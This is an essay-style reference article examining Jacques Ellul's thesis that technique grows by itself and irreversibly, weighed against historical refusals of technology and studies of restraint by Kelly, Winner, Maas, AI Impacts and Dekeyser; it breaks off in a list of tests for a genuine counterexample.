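# Deliberate Refusals of Technology and the Theory of Self-Augmenting Technique

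## What Ellul meant by the self-augmentation of technique

In the 1950s, Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist, jurist and lay theologian, argued that technique, the whole body of efficient methods, augments itself. He claimed that it grows through the efforts of nearly everyone, without anyone making a decisive choice, and that its progress within a given civilization is irreversible. Yet societies have turned down technologies they could have had. The United States gave up a supersonic airliner, some countries have renounced nuclear power, and many Amish churches forbid their members to own cars. Whether such refusals count against Ellul depends on what he claimed, and he made several claims that are easy to confuse.

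Ellul studied law at Bordeaux and Paris and taught in the law faculty at Bordeaux. Sociopedia's *Ellul, Jacques* lists Karl Marx, anarchism and the theologian Karl Barth among his influences. Ellul set out the thesis at length in *The Technological Society* (1954), but few people noticed at first. The English translation came out in 1964, after the novelist Aldous Huxley had recommended the French original to an American research centre. In *The Technological System* (1980), first published in French in 1977, Ellul restated the thesis, replied to critics and retreated on a few points.

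Ellul defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. He means efficiency for a given stage of development, so a method qualifies if it is the best that people can do at the time. Machines are only part of technique. It also includes filing systems, training plans for sprinters, propaganda campaigns and speed-reading courses, provided that someone has worked them out to get results. This breadth matters for any test of the theory, because a country that bans one machine has restricted only a small part of technique.

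Ellul is also harder to follow in English, which uses "technology" both for the methods (*technique* in French) and for the study of them (*technologie*). The translator of the 1977 book used "technology" throughout. *Ellul and Technique*, an introduction from the International Jacques Ellul Society, traces much misunderstanding of Ellul to the translations.

Ellul also limited his claims. In a foreword for American readers, he explains that he describes large groups and broad trends, leaves individual decisions out of account without denying them, and considers his forecast probable but not inevitable. The forecast could fail if there were a general war or an act of God, or if a growing number of people saw the threat to their freedom and resolved to change course. He therefore allowed for refusal in principle, but as an upheaval too vast to assess, which hardly describes an ordinary refusal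 by a parliament or a church. In the society around him he saw "not even a beginning of a solution".

### How technique grows

The process starts with small improvements. Ellul's stock example is the steam engine, which reached its mature form through a long series of minor alterations. Schools changed in much the same way. Reformers such as Maria Montessori gave a general direction, and thousands of teachers altered the methods in daily practice until whole systems had changed without anyone quite noticing. Factories collected such changes deliberately, using suggestion boxes for their workers. The improvements accumulate until a large step becomes possible, and by then, Ellul thinks, almost anyone competent who works on the problem will solve it.

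Ellul's evidence is that inventions tend to appear in several countries at once. He writes that by 1939 research on splitting the atom had reached almost the same point in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France. This suggests that the state of knowledge matters more than individual genius, but it is weaker evidence that technique advances on its own. Only one of those countries had a bomb by 1945, and Ellul attributes the difference to invasion, military defeat and a lack of means and raw materials. Circumstances outside technique decided which country got the bomb, although perhaps some country would have built one regardless.

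New methods also make further methods possible, as the internal-combustion engine did for the car and the submarine. Sometimes a new method creates a problem that requires another method to solve. Kitchen disposal units wash food scraps into rivers, where bacteria need a great deal of oxygen to break them down, so engineers must find a way to oxygenate the rivers. In the later book Ellul adds cases from farming. High-yield varieties of rice and wheat need chemical fertilizer, and once insects have adapted to pesticides, a farmer who stops spraying is worse off than before he began.

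Methods also spread from one field to another. Operational research, the mathematical analysis of decisions, began as an aid to certain military choices. Its practitioners soon found that the nature of the problem hardly mattered, and they applied it to decisions of every kind.

Ellul anticipated the obvious objection that technique cannot augment *itself* if thousands of technicians do the work. He answered that each engineer wants a better valve or a faster sorting machine, and nobody calculates, desires or chooses the overall growth that results. In 1977 he compared this growth to a market, which arises from countless separate offers and purchases without anyone setting out to create it, yet has its own laws. The comparison is a good one, but it also exposes a gap in his argument. People regulate markets and occasionally close them, so the fact that nobody chose an outcome does not show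 that nobody could prevent it.

### The two laws

In 1954 Ellul condensed all this into two laws. One is that "in a given civilization, technical progress is irreversible." The other is that technical progress tends to grow geometrically (2, 4, 8, 16) rather than arithmetically (2, 4, 6, 8).

Ellul argues that technique is irreversible because every invention leads to others in other fields, so the process neither stops nor runs backwards. He likens it to counting, where one can always add 1. This analogy is weak, since the lack of a highest number shows that one can go on counting, not that one must. Two of his other arguments are better. Industrial methods use up wood, coal, oil and even water, and only new inventions can make up for the loss. By 1977 he had added that firms and states have sunk billions into existing methods and thousands of people make their living from them, so nobody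 can scrap them all at once. These points explain why reversal is difficult, but they do not make it impossible, and the argument from sunk costs is weak against the refusal of something that nobody has yet built.

Ellul's law covers only what happens within a single civilization. Some procedures disappear when one civilization gives way to another, but he does not count this as a breach of the law, so the skills lost when an empire falls are not a counterexample. A fair test needs a society that survived and still went without a method.

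Ellul adds a further qualification that does more to protect the law. He writes that limitless progress is true of the ensemble of techniques, meaning all of them taken together, and "not of any particular technique". A single technique may meet a barrier, which may give way, as the sound barrier did for aircraft, or may hold. In the 1977 book he is more explicit, writing that a particular technology can obviously stop "for a certain period" and that growth that halts in one domain resumes in another. This restriction is easy to miss. *Technique and Control*, a recent study of Ellul's sociology, omits it when summarizing the two laws, though it includes the caveat about collapse. Because of the restriction, a critic cannot refute the law of irreversibility by pointing to the end of one line of aircraft or reactors. The law concerns the whole stock of methods, and no single refusal could make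 that stock shrink or stand still.

The geometric law rests on the idea that the more techniques there are, the more ways people can combine them. Modern propaganda, for instance, came from combining communications, psychology, commerce and authoritarian government. In 1977 Ellul wrote that four factors allow 24 combinations and five allow 120. These are the numbers of ways to order four or five things (4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, and 5 × 24 = 120), and they grow faster than any geometric progression because the multiplier rises with each new factor. But order seldom matters when engineers join two devices. If one counts only pairs, four factors give 6 and five give 10, and in the long run this number grows much more slowly than a geometric progression. Neither count shows how many of the combinations work or how many anyone will pay for.

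Ellul had written that limits no longer seemed to exist, but twenty years later he made a large concession. He was unconvinced by the popular figures for acceleration, and decided it was better to speak of a "potentiality" that would unfold without limit only if technique developed in a vacuum. In a real society it meets rising costs, shortages of trained people, institutions that cannot change several times in a few decades, and bureaucracies that smother research. He even suggested that people's anxiety about what innovation demands of them might prove the most effective curb, although he thought the protests of the early 1970s were emotional and might soon pass.

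### Growth "as if" by an inner force

The 1977 book restates the central thesis more carefully. Under self-augmentation, Ellul writes, "everything occurs as if" a force inside the technical system made it grow, with people playing no decisive part. The "as if" is deliberate, since Ellul denies that he has imagined a hidden being with intentions. People do all the inventing, but their surroundings turn whatever they want, try or dream towards technical growth, whether or not they intend it. The only exceptions he allows are countries outside the technical system and a "very tiny number of anti-technological individuals" within it.

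Ellul argues that when governments and companies decide to pay for research, a technical society has already formed the people who decide, and they choose only among the options available at the current state of technique. The decisions appear to be large ones, since by his own figures American spending on research and development rose from 300 million dollars in 1946 to 25 billion in 1971. His example is the planning for American space research after the Apollo programme. As he reads the planners' report, they reconsidered everything except whether to continue.

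*Technique and Control* finds that Ellul plays down the stimulus from states and firms, and the history of computing it recounts supports this. The Allied armies' need for accurate artillery calculations in the Second World War drove the early development of the electronic computer. The United States Department of Defense later built the network from which the internet grew. If officials funded this work because of what they wanted, officials who wanted other things might not have funded it. Ellul could answer that those officials, too, were products of their surroundings. But that answer fits every possible decision, so it gives no way to tell a conditioned choice from a free one, which makes the theory hard to test on this point.

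### Automatism

Automatism is a separate claim, about the choice between methods. In the 1954 account, once calculation and practice have shown one method to be the most efficient of those in use or in competition, people adopt it. Ellul calls this "the one best way". People no more choose between two technical methods with clear, measured results, he says, than they choose whether 4 is greater than 3. Nor is a surgical operation that has become possible a matter of choice. In his view, the person who seems to decide only records the result, which a machine could do as well. Automatism also means that when a calculated method enters a field people used to run by custom, talent or luck, it replaces the older, non-technical ways. His example is politics after Lenin.

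Self-augmentation, by contrast, concerns how the stock of methods grows. It could occur without automatism. A country might invent new methods every year but adopt only those its religion permits, leaving some of the most efficient unused. Automatism could also occur without growth, if a country always adopted the most efficient method available but invented nothing. Ellul believes that in modern societies each reinforces the other, since prompt adoption brings new difficulties and new combinations, which create a need for further methods.

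The comparison with 3 and 4 works only where there is a single scale. Methods usually differ in cost, speed, safety and noise, so which one is most efficient depends on how much weight each of these gets. Ellul answers that people who drop an excellent method have merely found it less efficient from another point of view, and much of the later argument about refusals is about whether that answer is more than a redefinition of efficiency. He also loosened the claim in 1977 by granting that several routes may be open at the start. His example is nuclear power, where the United States began with enriched uranium and France and Britain with natural uranium, until costly trials showed, he says, that only enriched uranium was usable. He concluded this too quickly, since Canada built its power reactors to run on natural uranium and they have supplied electricity for decades.

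Automatism also had exceptions in 1954. Ellul noted that companies bought patents to keep new machines idle, and that in 1933 someone acquired the machinery of England's largest glass factory and destroyed it. He took these as signs of a struggle that automatism was bound to win, and he predicted that it would crush capitalism, which has not happened.

Ellul's 1977 book is inconsistent about deliberate renunciation. Within a few lines he asserts that "at no time does man forgo using a technological apparatus" and then calls such renunciation "very rare", giving the American supersonic airliner as an example. He accepted that people in earlier societies had chosen among techniques for many reasons, of which efficiency was only one, but claimed that modern people no longer do. If a modern society knowingly declines an available method that is more efficient than the one it uses, automatism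 is at most a tendency, and one can then ask how strong it is and what overcomes it. Such a refusal is much less of a challenge to the law of irreversibility, which applies only to the ensemble of techniques. The challenge to self-augmentation depends on the scale of refusal. One refusal leaves the growth of the whole untouched, but refusals that last and spread would show people deciding its direction, which is the kind of decisive intervention Ellul said was missing.

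## The view that refusals leave the theory standing

A defender of Ellul can accept that countries and churches turn technologies down. But the ensemble qualification protects only the law of irreversibility, so automatism needs other defences. Ellul had several, but only the better ones imply what should happen when a technology is next refused, while the rest redescribe past refusals.

### Refusal as a search for something better

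Ellul replies that people drop an excellent method only when it proves less efficient in some other respect, and he bases this on cases from industry. Firms that had concentrated production in giant plants later tried to disperse it. Others dropped systems that had set production records, accepting lower output per worker in return for steadier output. In his view, the managers were still perfecting the method.

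He is probably right about these cases. The managers wanted output both before and after the change, so it was a correction and should not be counted as a refusal of technique.

The reply becomes empty when the people who refuse want something else. If a village rejects a faster road to keep its trees, one can call the road "less efficient at preserving trees", but any refusal can be described that way, so the description has no predictive value. Ellul's claim was narrower. He wrote that when drivers' speed conflicts with roadside trees, speed wins without any deliberation, and he cited a French official bulletin of 1969 on the felling of trees beside highways. This is a testable prediction, because a government that regularly kept the trees and accepted slower traffic would be evidence against it.

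The reply also fails to cover the companies that bought patents to keep better machines idle. They did so for profit, and Ellul did not claim that the old machines were more efficient from another point of view. He predicted instead that automatism would crush capitalism, which was wrong but a bolder answer than the reply.

### What the supersonic airliner costs Ellul

In 1977 Ellul conceded that the United States had deliberately given up its supersonic airliner, then turned immediately to container ships. He had drawn attention to them in 1950, when there were only a few. By 1968 the terminal at Port Elizabeth, New Jersey, had machines and buildings covering 21 hectares. He says shipping could not have avoided the change, in effect setting one abandoned aircraft against an entire industry that converted to containers.

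But once Ellul admits an exception, his rule that people never forgo a technical device becomes a claim about how often they do, which he would need to support by counting cases. He counts neither the technologies that societies have refused nor those they had a serious chance to refuse.

A worse difficulty is that the rarity of refusals shows at most that people seldom refuse a technique, whereas Ellul needs them to be unable to. He maintains that a person who seems to choose a technique "could not make any other choice". If Americans were able to give up the airliner, this is false of them, and the success of container ships no longer shows that shippers were unable to refuse. The shippers may simply not have wanted to. Nobody concludes that patients are unable to refuse an anaesthetic just because few of them do.

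He could have avoided the concession by calling the airliner inefficient, and he may have done so a few pages earlier. There, as an example of choosing between technical options by trial, he mentions a long-range supersonic aircraft with "variable geometry" that the Americans abandoned after spending millions of dollars. This fits Boeing's first design for the same airliner, whose wings were to swing back in flight. If he means the same project both times, he says in one place that it was rejected on technical grounds and in the other that it was renounced. Both could be partly true, since giving up a type of wing is a different decision from giving up the aircraft, but he does not distinguish the two decisions.

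Refusals count less against self-augmentation, because Ellul expects growth that stops in one field to resume in another. In 1972 the French physicist Louis Leprince-Ringuet wondered what applied research would do after the cuts to space and nuclear budgets. "Have no fear," Ellul answered. He expected a delay that might look like a crisis, after which growth would start again wherever it could. He points out that the United States, after two or three years of doubt about its research spending, turned towards technologies for cleaning up the environment.

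This amounts to a loose prediction that the engineers and money released by a refusal will go into other technical work. But Ellul sets no time limit and names no field in advance, so a critic could wait indefinitely for the prediction to fail. It also concerns only the amount of technical work. A country that gives up a fast aircraft and cleans its rivers has changed the direction of technical growth, even if it employs as many engineers as before.

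### The few who stay outside

Ellul exempts a few anti-technological individuals in the same passage where he insists that no one escapes. The exemption looks hasty, but it makes more sense alongside his foreword for American readers, where he denies that individual acts now have any influence on social, political or economic mechanisms. On that view, a hermit could give up electricity without affecting the power stations.

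If refusing is the only mark of an exempt person, however, Ellul is claiming that everyone takes part except those who do not. The claim avoids being empty because he limits the exemption to a very small number of people acting as individuals. He should therefore expect refusers to remain few and scattered. He leaves no place for a community that refuses as a body, brings up its children to do the same and grows from one generation to the next, since it would be neither a lone individual nor a nation outside the technical system. This is why the Amish matter more to the dispute than their numbers would suggest.

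### The price of declining

Ellul's best argument is that people who refuse technique still have to compete with those who use it. In 1954 he wrote that anyone who keeps to traditional, personal or moral means will lose this competition. They could win by adopting technique, but would then give up the freedom that refusal was meant to protect. Following Serge Tchakotin, a writer on political propaganda, Ellul held that only propaganda can counter propaganda, and that appeals to culture or religion are useless against it. He also believed that German military technique enabled Hitler to hold out for three years against enemies who had about five times his men and machines.

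The argument holds even if people are still willing to refuse. If half of all firms or states declined a powerful method, they would shrink or fall to their rivals, and eventually nearly all the survivors would be users. Nineteenth-century China is an example. The American political theorist Langdon Winner mentions the active opposition to modern technology there in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), his study of the fear that technology has escaped control. In such cases, he notes, industrial development had to wait until a colonial power or an internal upheaval had overcome the opposition. Winner counts this as support for the view that societies choose their technologies, but it supports Ellul at least as well, because the choice lasted only until someone stronger ended it.

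Scientists have faced a similar dilemma. Winner quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), who wrote in 1947 that he and his colleagues could not suppress their discoveries, and that trying to would leave the work to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. The physicist Werner Heisenberg reasoned similarly that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have done so a few years later. This argument is persuasive about one scientist acting alone, but much less so about scientists who agree to stop together. Even a few years' delay could have mattered, because Hahn made his discovery at the end of 1938, and a later discovery might have put the atomic bomb beyond the end of the war.

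The dilemma implies that people who decline a method their rivals can use against them will either give in or lose. Unlike the appeal to hidden inefficiency, this prediction could be proved wrong. The dilemma also implies that refusals should survive where the rival's gain does the refuser little harm. For example, a country without a supersonic airliner may lose export orders, which is far less serious than losing a war.

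Even in war, the prediction is only partly right. Ellul quotes Hitler's remark that an enemy must learn to fight poison gas with poison gas. Competition did compel the main armies in Europe during the Second World War to stock gas, but they did not use it against each other in battle. Germany also lost to the side with more men and machines, despite all its technique.

### Kelly's survey of prohibitions

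Ellul never counted refusals, but Kevin Kelly tried to in *What Technology Wants* (2010). Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* who is much more optimistic about technology than Ellul was, looked for every large-scale prohibition of the past thousand years. He included official injunctions against a specific technology by a nation, a culture or a religious group, but left out local bans and technologies that people had merely ignored. He found about 40 cases.

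A few bans lasted for centuries. According to Kelly, Japan's ban on guns and Ming China's ban on ships of exploration each lasted three centuries, and a ban on silk spinning in Italy lasted two. Others were brief or ineffective. The guild of scribes delayed printing in Paris by only 20 years. Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139, but soldiers kept using it throughout the ban's 50 years. Florence forbade its bankers to use Arabic numerals in their accounts in 1299, while the rest of Italy adopted them. Kelly plotted the length of each ban against the year it began, found that bans were getting shorter, and concluded that technologies "can be postponed but not stopped".

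Kelly's sample cannot support that conclusion. He states that the chart includes only prohibitions that have ended, so every ban on it was bound to look temporary. This rule would also make later bans look shorter even if bans were as durable as before. Suppose that in every period a third of bans last 20 years, a third 100 years and a third 300 years. By 2010 all the bans from 1600 have ended, and they lasted 140 years on average. Of the bans from 1850, the 300-year ones are still in force, so the finished ones average 60 years. Of those from 1950, only the 20-year bans have ended. The chart would therefore show a fall from 140 years to 20. To avoid this, Kelly would have had to include the bans still in force and treat the time each had lasted so far as a minimum.

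The individual figures are also unreliable. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, an online version of the survey, Kelly says Japan's ban on guns lasted one century instead of three. An error of that size matters because the survey has only about 40 cases, and only a handful of them are long. The survey may also miss successful early refusals altogether, because a device that nobody was allowed to develop leaves historians little evidence.

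Kelly's definition deliberately excludes other refusals, such as a legislature's decision to stop paying for an aircraft, which is not an injunction against it. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence, opens with another case that a ban doesn't explain. Apart from plants already under way, the United States completed no new nuclear plants between 1978 and 2023. The essay argues that bans or crushing regulation can halt one industry while the rest of society keeps advancing. Ellul could easily accept that, but it is awkward for Kelly because 45 years is a long time for a modern technology to stand still.

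Another of Kelly's findings undercuts his conclusion. He says that most prohibitions do not last much longer than an accepted technology normally takes to become obsolete. But if a ban lasts until the technology is obsolete, the people concerned have gone without it for its whole useful life, so the ban has prevented its use rather than postponed it.

Kelly often judges bans by whether the technology disappears worldwide. He observes that some countries prohibited genetically modified crops, but the area planted with them was growing by 9 per cent a year worldwide, and the output of nuclear power by 2 per cent. The only worldwide renunciation he thought might be working was the reduction in nuclear weapons, from 65,000 in 1986 to 20,000 when he wrote, and even then more countries were becoming able to build them. These figures show that one country's ban does not abolish a technology elsewhere,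 but not that the country failed to refuse it, which is what matters for automatism. The survey is still modestly useful as a warning that many official bans have ended and some never worked.

### Winner's more moderate version

Winner defends Ellul without claiming that refusal is impossible. He thinks Ellul is wrong to equate science with technique and to picture discovery as a smooth accumulation. He also asks whether Ellul has assumed what he claims to find, since anyone who studies only the overall rate of technical progress will see no individual decisions in it. But Winner complains that critics often refute a position Ellul never held. Ellul accepts that governments decide which research to fund, and claims only that such choices are insignificant compared with the whole body of techniques.

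Winner reads self-augmentation as a conditional claim that technique will expand rapidly if people everywhere are willing to seek and use innovations, every technical field has organised groups working in it, and there is a stock of existing techniques to combine and modify. This is easier to test than Ellul's talk of an inner force. Each refusal is a small piece of evidence that the willingness is not universal. If refusals became common enough, that condition would no longer hold and the expansion should slow.

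In 1977 Winner saw little sign of that. He knew of one moratorium on research, in which an international group of molecular biologists paused part of their work with DNA in 1974 and 1975, and he thought it predictable that it did not last. The biologists lifted it once they had decided that the existing safeguards were adequate. But the pause was meant for checking the danger, and it ended when they were satisfied, so it is little evidence of whether they could have kept to a longer moratorium. Winner himself denied that technical outcomes are inevitable "in any absolute sense".

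Winner's own explanation for the scarcity of refusals is drift. People choose a technology for a particular purpose, and it then changes their lives in ways that nobody chose. In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi of Sevettijärvi, in Finland, began to herd reindeer with snowmobiles instead of skis and dog sleds. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto, whose study Winner uses, found that the machines let them finish the annual roundup in a single operation. But the tame animals went back to the wild and the herds bred less, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines, so they sold their stock and gave up herding, and a highly equal society soon became unequal.

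People who will lose from a technology therefore often realise this too late to organise against it. This implies that refusals should be more common when the harm is clear beforehand, as with the noise of supersonic aircraft, than when it appears only after millions of people have adopted the technology, as with the car. It also suggests that a society could refuse more often if it found out sooner what a technology would do. Winner doubted that research and better-informed pressure groups would be enough, because he thought modern societies did not want to know. In his view, they had come to count on technology doing more than anyone intended, and they called the result progress.

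## The view that refusals show technical growth can be stopped

In 1977 Winner knew of only one moratorium on research. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on the governance of artificial intelligence, has since listed about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though he says many need much further analysis. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal website Verfassungsblog, he argues that people underestimate how often societies have held back, even from technologies that many contemporaries thought inevitable. If he is right, the willingness to use innovations, on which Winner's version of the theory depends, is less consistent than Winner believed.

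### Maas's kinds of delay and abandonment

Maas uses "restraint" for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from use. His list of cases is broader and includes long delays of every sort. People wove cloth for five thousand years before anyone saw the opportunity for the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Bureaucratic infighting slowed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles. Research on neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have lost decades because early funding and attention went to programs that manipulate explicit symbols. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car to local taste, and he also includes government orders such as the Tokugawa shogunate's ban on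 firearms in Japan.

Few of these delays were refusals, apart from the government orders. Nobody turned down the flying shuttle before 1733, and India and the Soviet Union eventually got their weapons. The shuttle is still a problem for Ellul, who thought almost anyone competent would find the next step once enough small improvements had accumulated. Weavers went without the shuttle for millennia, though it needed little more than wood, cord and a few wheels. He could reply that he was describing modern societies, which pay thousands of people to look for such improvements.

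The abandoned projects are closer to refusals. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon meant to scatter radioactive material. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, a planned national computer network. The physicist Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb, which would have been some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

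Even so, these projects ended for different reasons. Project West Ford, also on the list, was an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communication. The needles were launched in 1963, but satellites soon did the job better, which makes this a substitution. The United States also abandoned a cruise missile with a nuclear ramjet, but Russia has since been testing its own nuclear-powered cruise missile. It is hard to think of a target that would have justified Teller's bomb.

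### Why restraint may be undercounted

Maas's best argument is that the historical evidence underrepresents refusals. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but a design that nobody built becomes a footnote at most. Sometimes the technology is so absent today that historians have no reason to suspect anyone considered it. They may also misread the cases they do know about. When a state gives up a powerful technology because it seems too risky or wrong, later observers tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

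In a later essay on premodern technology, *No True Scotland*, Maas borrows an example from Benjamin Breen. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall in what is now Peshawar. Lightning repeatedly set them on fire until they had burned down. If buildings that large can vanish, a plan that nobody carried out is likely to leave even less evidence.

This bias is real, but it does not show how common restraint was, because designs that engineers dropped for not working also leave few records. Suppose historians know of 100 abandoned projects, 20 given up on principle and 80 for poor performance. If nine in ten projects of each kind have left no trace, the true totals are 200 and 800, and the share given up on principle is still one in five. That share is too low only if principled refusals disappear from the record more often than failures do, or if historians mistake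 them for failures. Maas gives a reason to expect such mistakes, but historians also make the opposite mistake, since officials who cancel a failing project may prefer to say they acted on principle.

The argument also becomes empty if one treats every apparent failure as disguised restraint, just as Ellul's does when he finds a hidden inefficiency behind every refusal.

### Temptations that people resisted

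Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes the broader claim in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Many of the possible technologies would be worthless, but she also lists valuable ones that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. For example, the United States Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about half a million people a year worldwide. The ban did not stop the trials permanently, but it delayed them by about thirty years.

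Her most interesting example is the cloning and genetic modification of humans. She notes that countries barely pursue either, even though doing so would make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. This bears on Ellul's argument that those who decline a method will lose to those who use it, because nearly all the rivals are declining. The competitive pressure is weak in this case, though, since a country would wait a generation for any advantage from genetically modified children, whereas a better weapon can decide a war within months.

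Grace also argues that economic forces are weaker than people think, even where nobody resists a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. The delay is good evidence that need alone does not produce inventions promptly, but it does little to refute automatism, because Fleming had no purified drug for anyone to adopt. After researchers at Oxford purified penicillin, the Allies were mass-producing it within a few years.

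She suspects that people who discuss the risks of AI treat any pressure, however slight, as irresistible and any temporary delay as worthless. Kelly's conclusion about prohibitions could lead readers to make the same mistake.

AI Impacts has tried to collect such cases using stricter criteria than Maas. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. The researchers want to know when ethical concerns, or risks to other people, can overcome a large and concrete incentive. Their definition excludes projects dropped merely because they cost too much. It also excludes some refusals that matter to the dispute with Ellul, such as an Amish church's ban on cars to protect its own way of life.

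Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, studied nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that challenge trials for covid vaccines would have been worth between 1 and 10 trillion dollars and saved between 100,000 and a million lives. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that injecting aerosols into the stratosphere to offset global warming, a form of geoengineering, would have a direct cost of 1 to 10 billion dollars a year and a worldwide benefit of 1 to 10 trillion a year by mid-century. Large countries hold back because they know too little about the risks. Their knowledge is limited partly because most climate scientists and some environmental groups oppose the research.

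In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa (2023), also of AI Impacts, draws lessons from the three studies. He observes that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they have reason to be cautious even when the forgone benefits run to billions.

Korzekwa also describes how a refusal can reinforce itself. Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, and at first this was true of nuclear plants. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so builders learned less about making them cheap and safe, and the high costs then discouraged further building. Similarly, critics oppose geoengineering experiments because nobody has shown them to be safe, but nobody can show this without doing experiments. Someone who sees that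 a technology is expensive today may therefore conclude that people refused it because of its cost, even though the refusal helped make it expensive. This makes Maas's claim about misreading much more plausible.

Korzekwa recognises a weakness in this argument: it is unclear who could have collected the benefits. Much of the gain from cleaner air or earlier vaccines would have gone to the public, and a company does not resist temptation by passing up money it could never have earned. He cannot tell whether the temptation was closer to 10 billion dollars or to a trillion. This doubt applies less to geoengineering, because AI Impacts expects a large country to gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year, more than the whole direct cost, if the method works as planned.

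In its essay on muddling along, AI Impacts adds that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because other countries can copy a finished design and see what it is good for. If so, the most effective refusals will often be the earliest, which are also the most likely to leave no record.

### Choosing designs and breaking machines

Some historians and sociologists also criticize Ellul by denying that efficiency decides which designs win. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued this in 1984 using the history of the bicycle. Athletic young men admired the high-wheeled model for its speed and daring, while many women and older riders thought it dangerous because it threw people on their heads. Inventors offered the air-filled tyre to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists scoffed at it until riders using it began to win races. People had to settle what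 a bicycle was for before they could say which was best, so the choice was nothing like seeing that 4 is greater than 3. But the riders all ended up with bicycles, so the study shows people choosing between designs, which is easier than going without the technology.

The historian Thomas Misa noticed that the scale of a study tends to influence its conclusion. Scholars who examine firms and workshops find people making choices, while those who survey whole societies over long periods conclude that machines drive history. Winner had much the same doubt about Ellul's method.

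In *Are technologies inevitable*, Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, gives arguments for and against inevitability. Technologies can combine in an enormous number of ways, inventors explore them haphazardly, and a design that gets an early lead by accident tends to keep it. Ellul also cited the number of possible combinations, to argue that growth would never stop. But if there are far more combinations than anyone can try, growth could continue while its direction depended on accident or choice. Clancy also points out that only a small share of possible technologies may be useful, and that inventors can probably discover the same regularities of nature by many routes. A society that refused one route might then develop similar technologies by another.

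*Techno-Negative* (2026), by the geographer Thomas Dekeyser, is a history of the outright rejection of technology. It runs from ancient Greece to Clodo, a secret group of French computer workers who burned and bombed computer firms in the early 1980s. Dekeyser finds that most new technologies have faced small groups of people trying to undo them. These people, he finds, were usually arguing about what it means to be human as well as about work or money.

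In *"Technophobe!" A Short History of an Insult*, an extract from the book, Dekeyser argues that the word "technophobe" treats a reasoned position as a psychological defect, so nobody has to examine the reasons. One example is MOVE, a commune founded in Philadelphia in 1972, which renounced electricity, machinery and running water. Newspapers attributed this to an irrational fear of progress, though the founder had written a manifesto explaining it. In 1985, after years of armed conflict with the group, the police bombed its house and killed 11 people.

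But wanting to stop a technology is not enough to stop it. Clodo's fires did not prevent computers from spreading through France. Dekeyser told Computer Weekly that early mercantilist states in Europe backed guild members who sabotaged new labour-saving devices. By 1811, when English textile workers known as the Luddites began breaking machines, the state had changed sides, and it hanged many of them. The contrast suggests that the success of a refusal depends heavily on who has power and what they want. Dekeyser does not think refusal has become easier. In a podcast from the University of Minnesota Press, he says that computing now pervades work and social life so much that it is hard even to imagine doing without it, a view close to Ellul's.

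### How many were ordinary failures?

When Maas's essay appeared on an online forum, a reader named Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel raised the main objection to it, asking whether the listed technologies had lost out for cultural and historical reasons or for ordinary technological, economic and military ones. He singled out the electric car, but other entries are open to the same doubt. Maas cites cost as well as risk for nuclear-powered aircraft. He also includes the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year American military programme to develop "machines that think", which lost its funding in the early 1990s to more applied uses such as modelling nuclear explosions. Ellul could easily explain that case, since officials moved money from a method that had disappointed them to one that promised results.

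Culture partly determines what people find useful, as the bicycle shows. One could reply that cultural reasons therefore cannot be separated from economic ones, but if they could not be separated at all, no case would count for or against Ellul.

Maas concedes that it can be hard to tell exactly why people held back. In some cases they apparently thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and in others the cause was political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure only in "a few cases", and even these cases need checking. He credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but the Americans stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, five years before states signed the treaty against hostile uses of weather modification. The treaty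 therefore cannot be why the Americans stopped, though it may have discouraged anyone from starting again.

A long list of cancelled projects is compatible with automatism, because people who always chose the most efficient method would also cancel many projects. The view has to rest on cases in which people stopped for some reason other than poor performance. A few such cases would refute strict automatism, but not self-augmentation.

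The best evidence would be cost estimates, test reports and minutes that record what the decision-makers believed at the time. The technology's current performance is a poor guide, because the refusal may itself have kept it expensive or crude. A minister who expected an aircraft to fly well and make money, but cancelled it because of the noise, did what Ellul said nobody could do, even if those expectations were wrong.

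## What would count as a genuine counterexample

Ellul never specified what a counterexample would look like, but it has to rule out the replies open to his defenders. If a minister cancels a promising aircraft because of its noise, for example, they could say that the country could never have built it, that the next government revived it, or that a fast train soon carried the same passengers. The six tests below are this reference's own. They combine Ellul's wording with the definition AI Impacts uses to identify resisted temptations, which requires that someone gave up substantial value.

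- Availability: the refuser had the technology or could have got it.
- Advantage: the technology offered the refuser a measurable gain.
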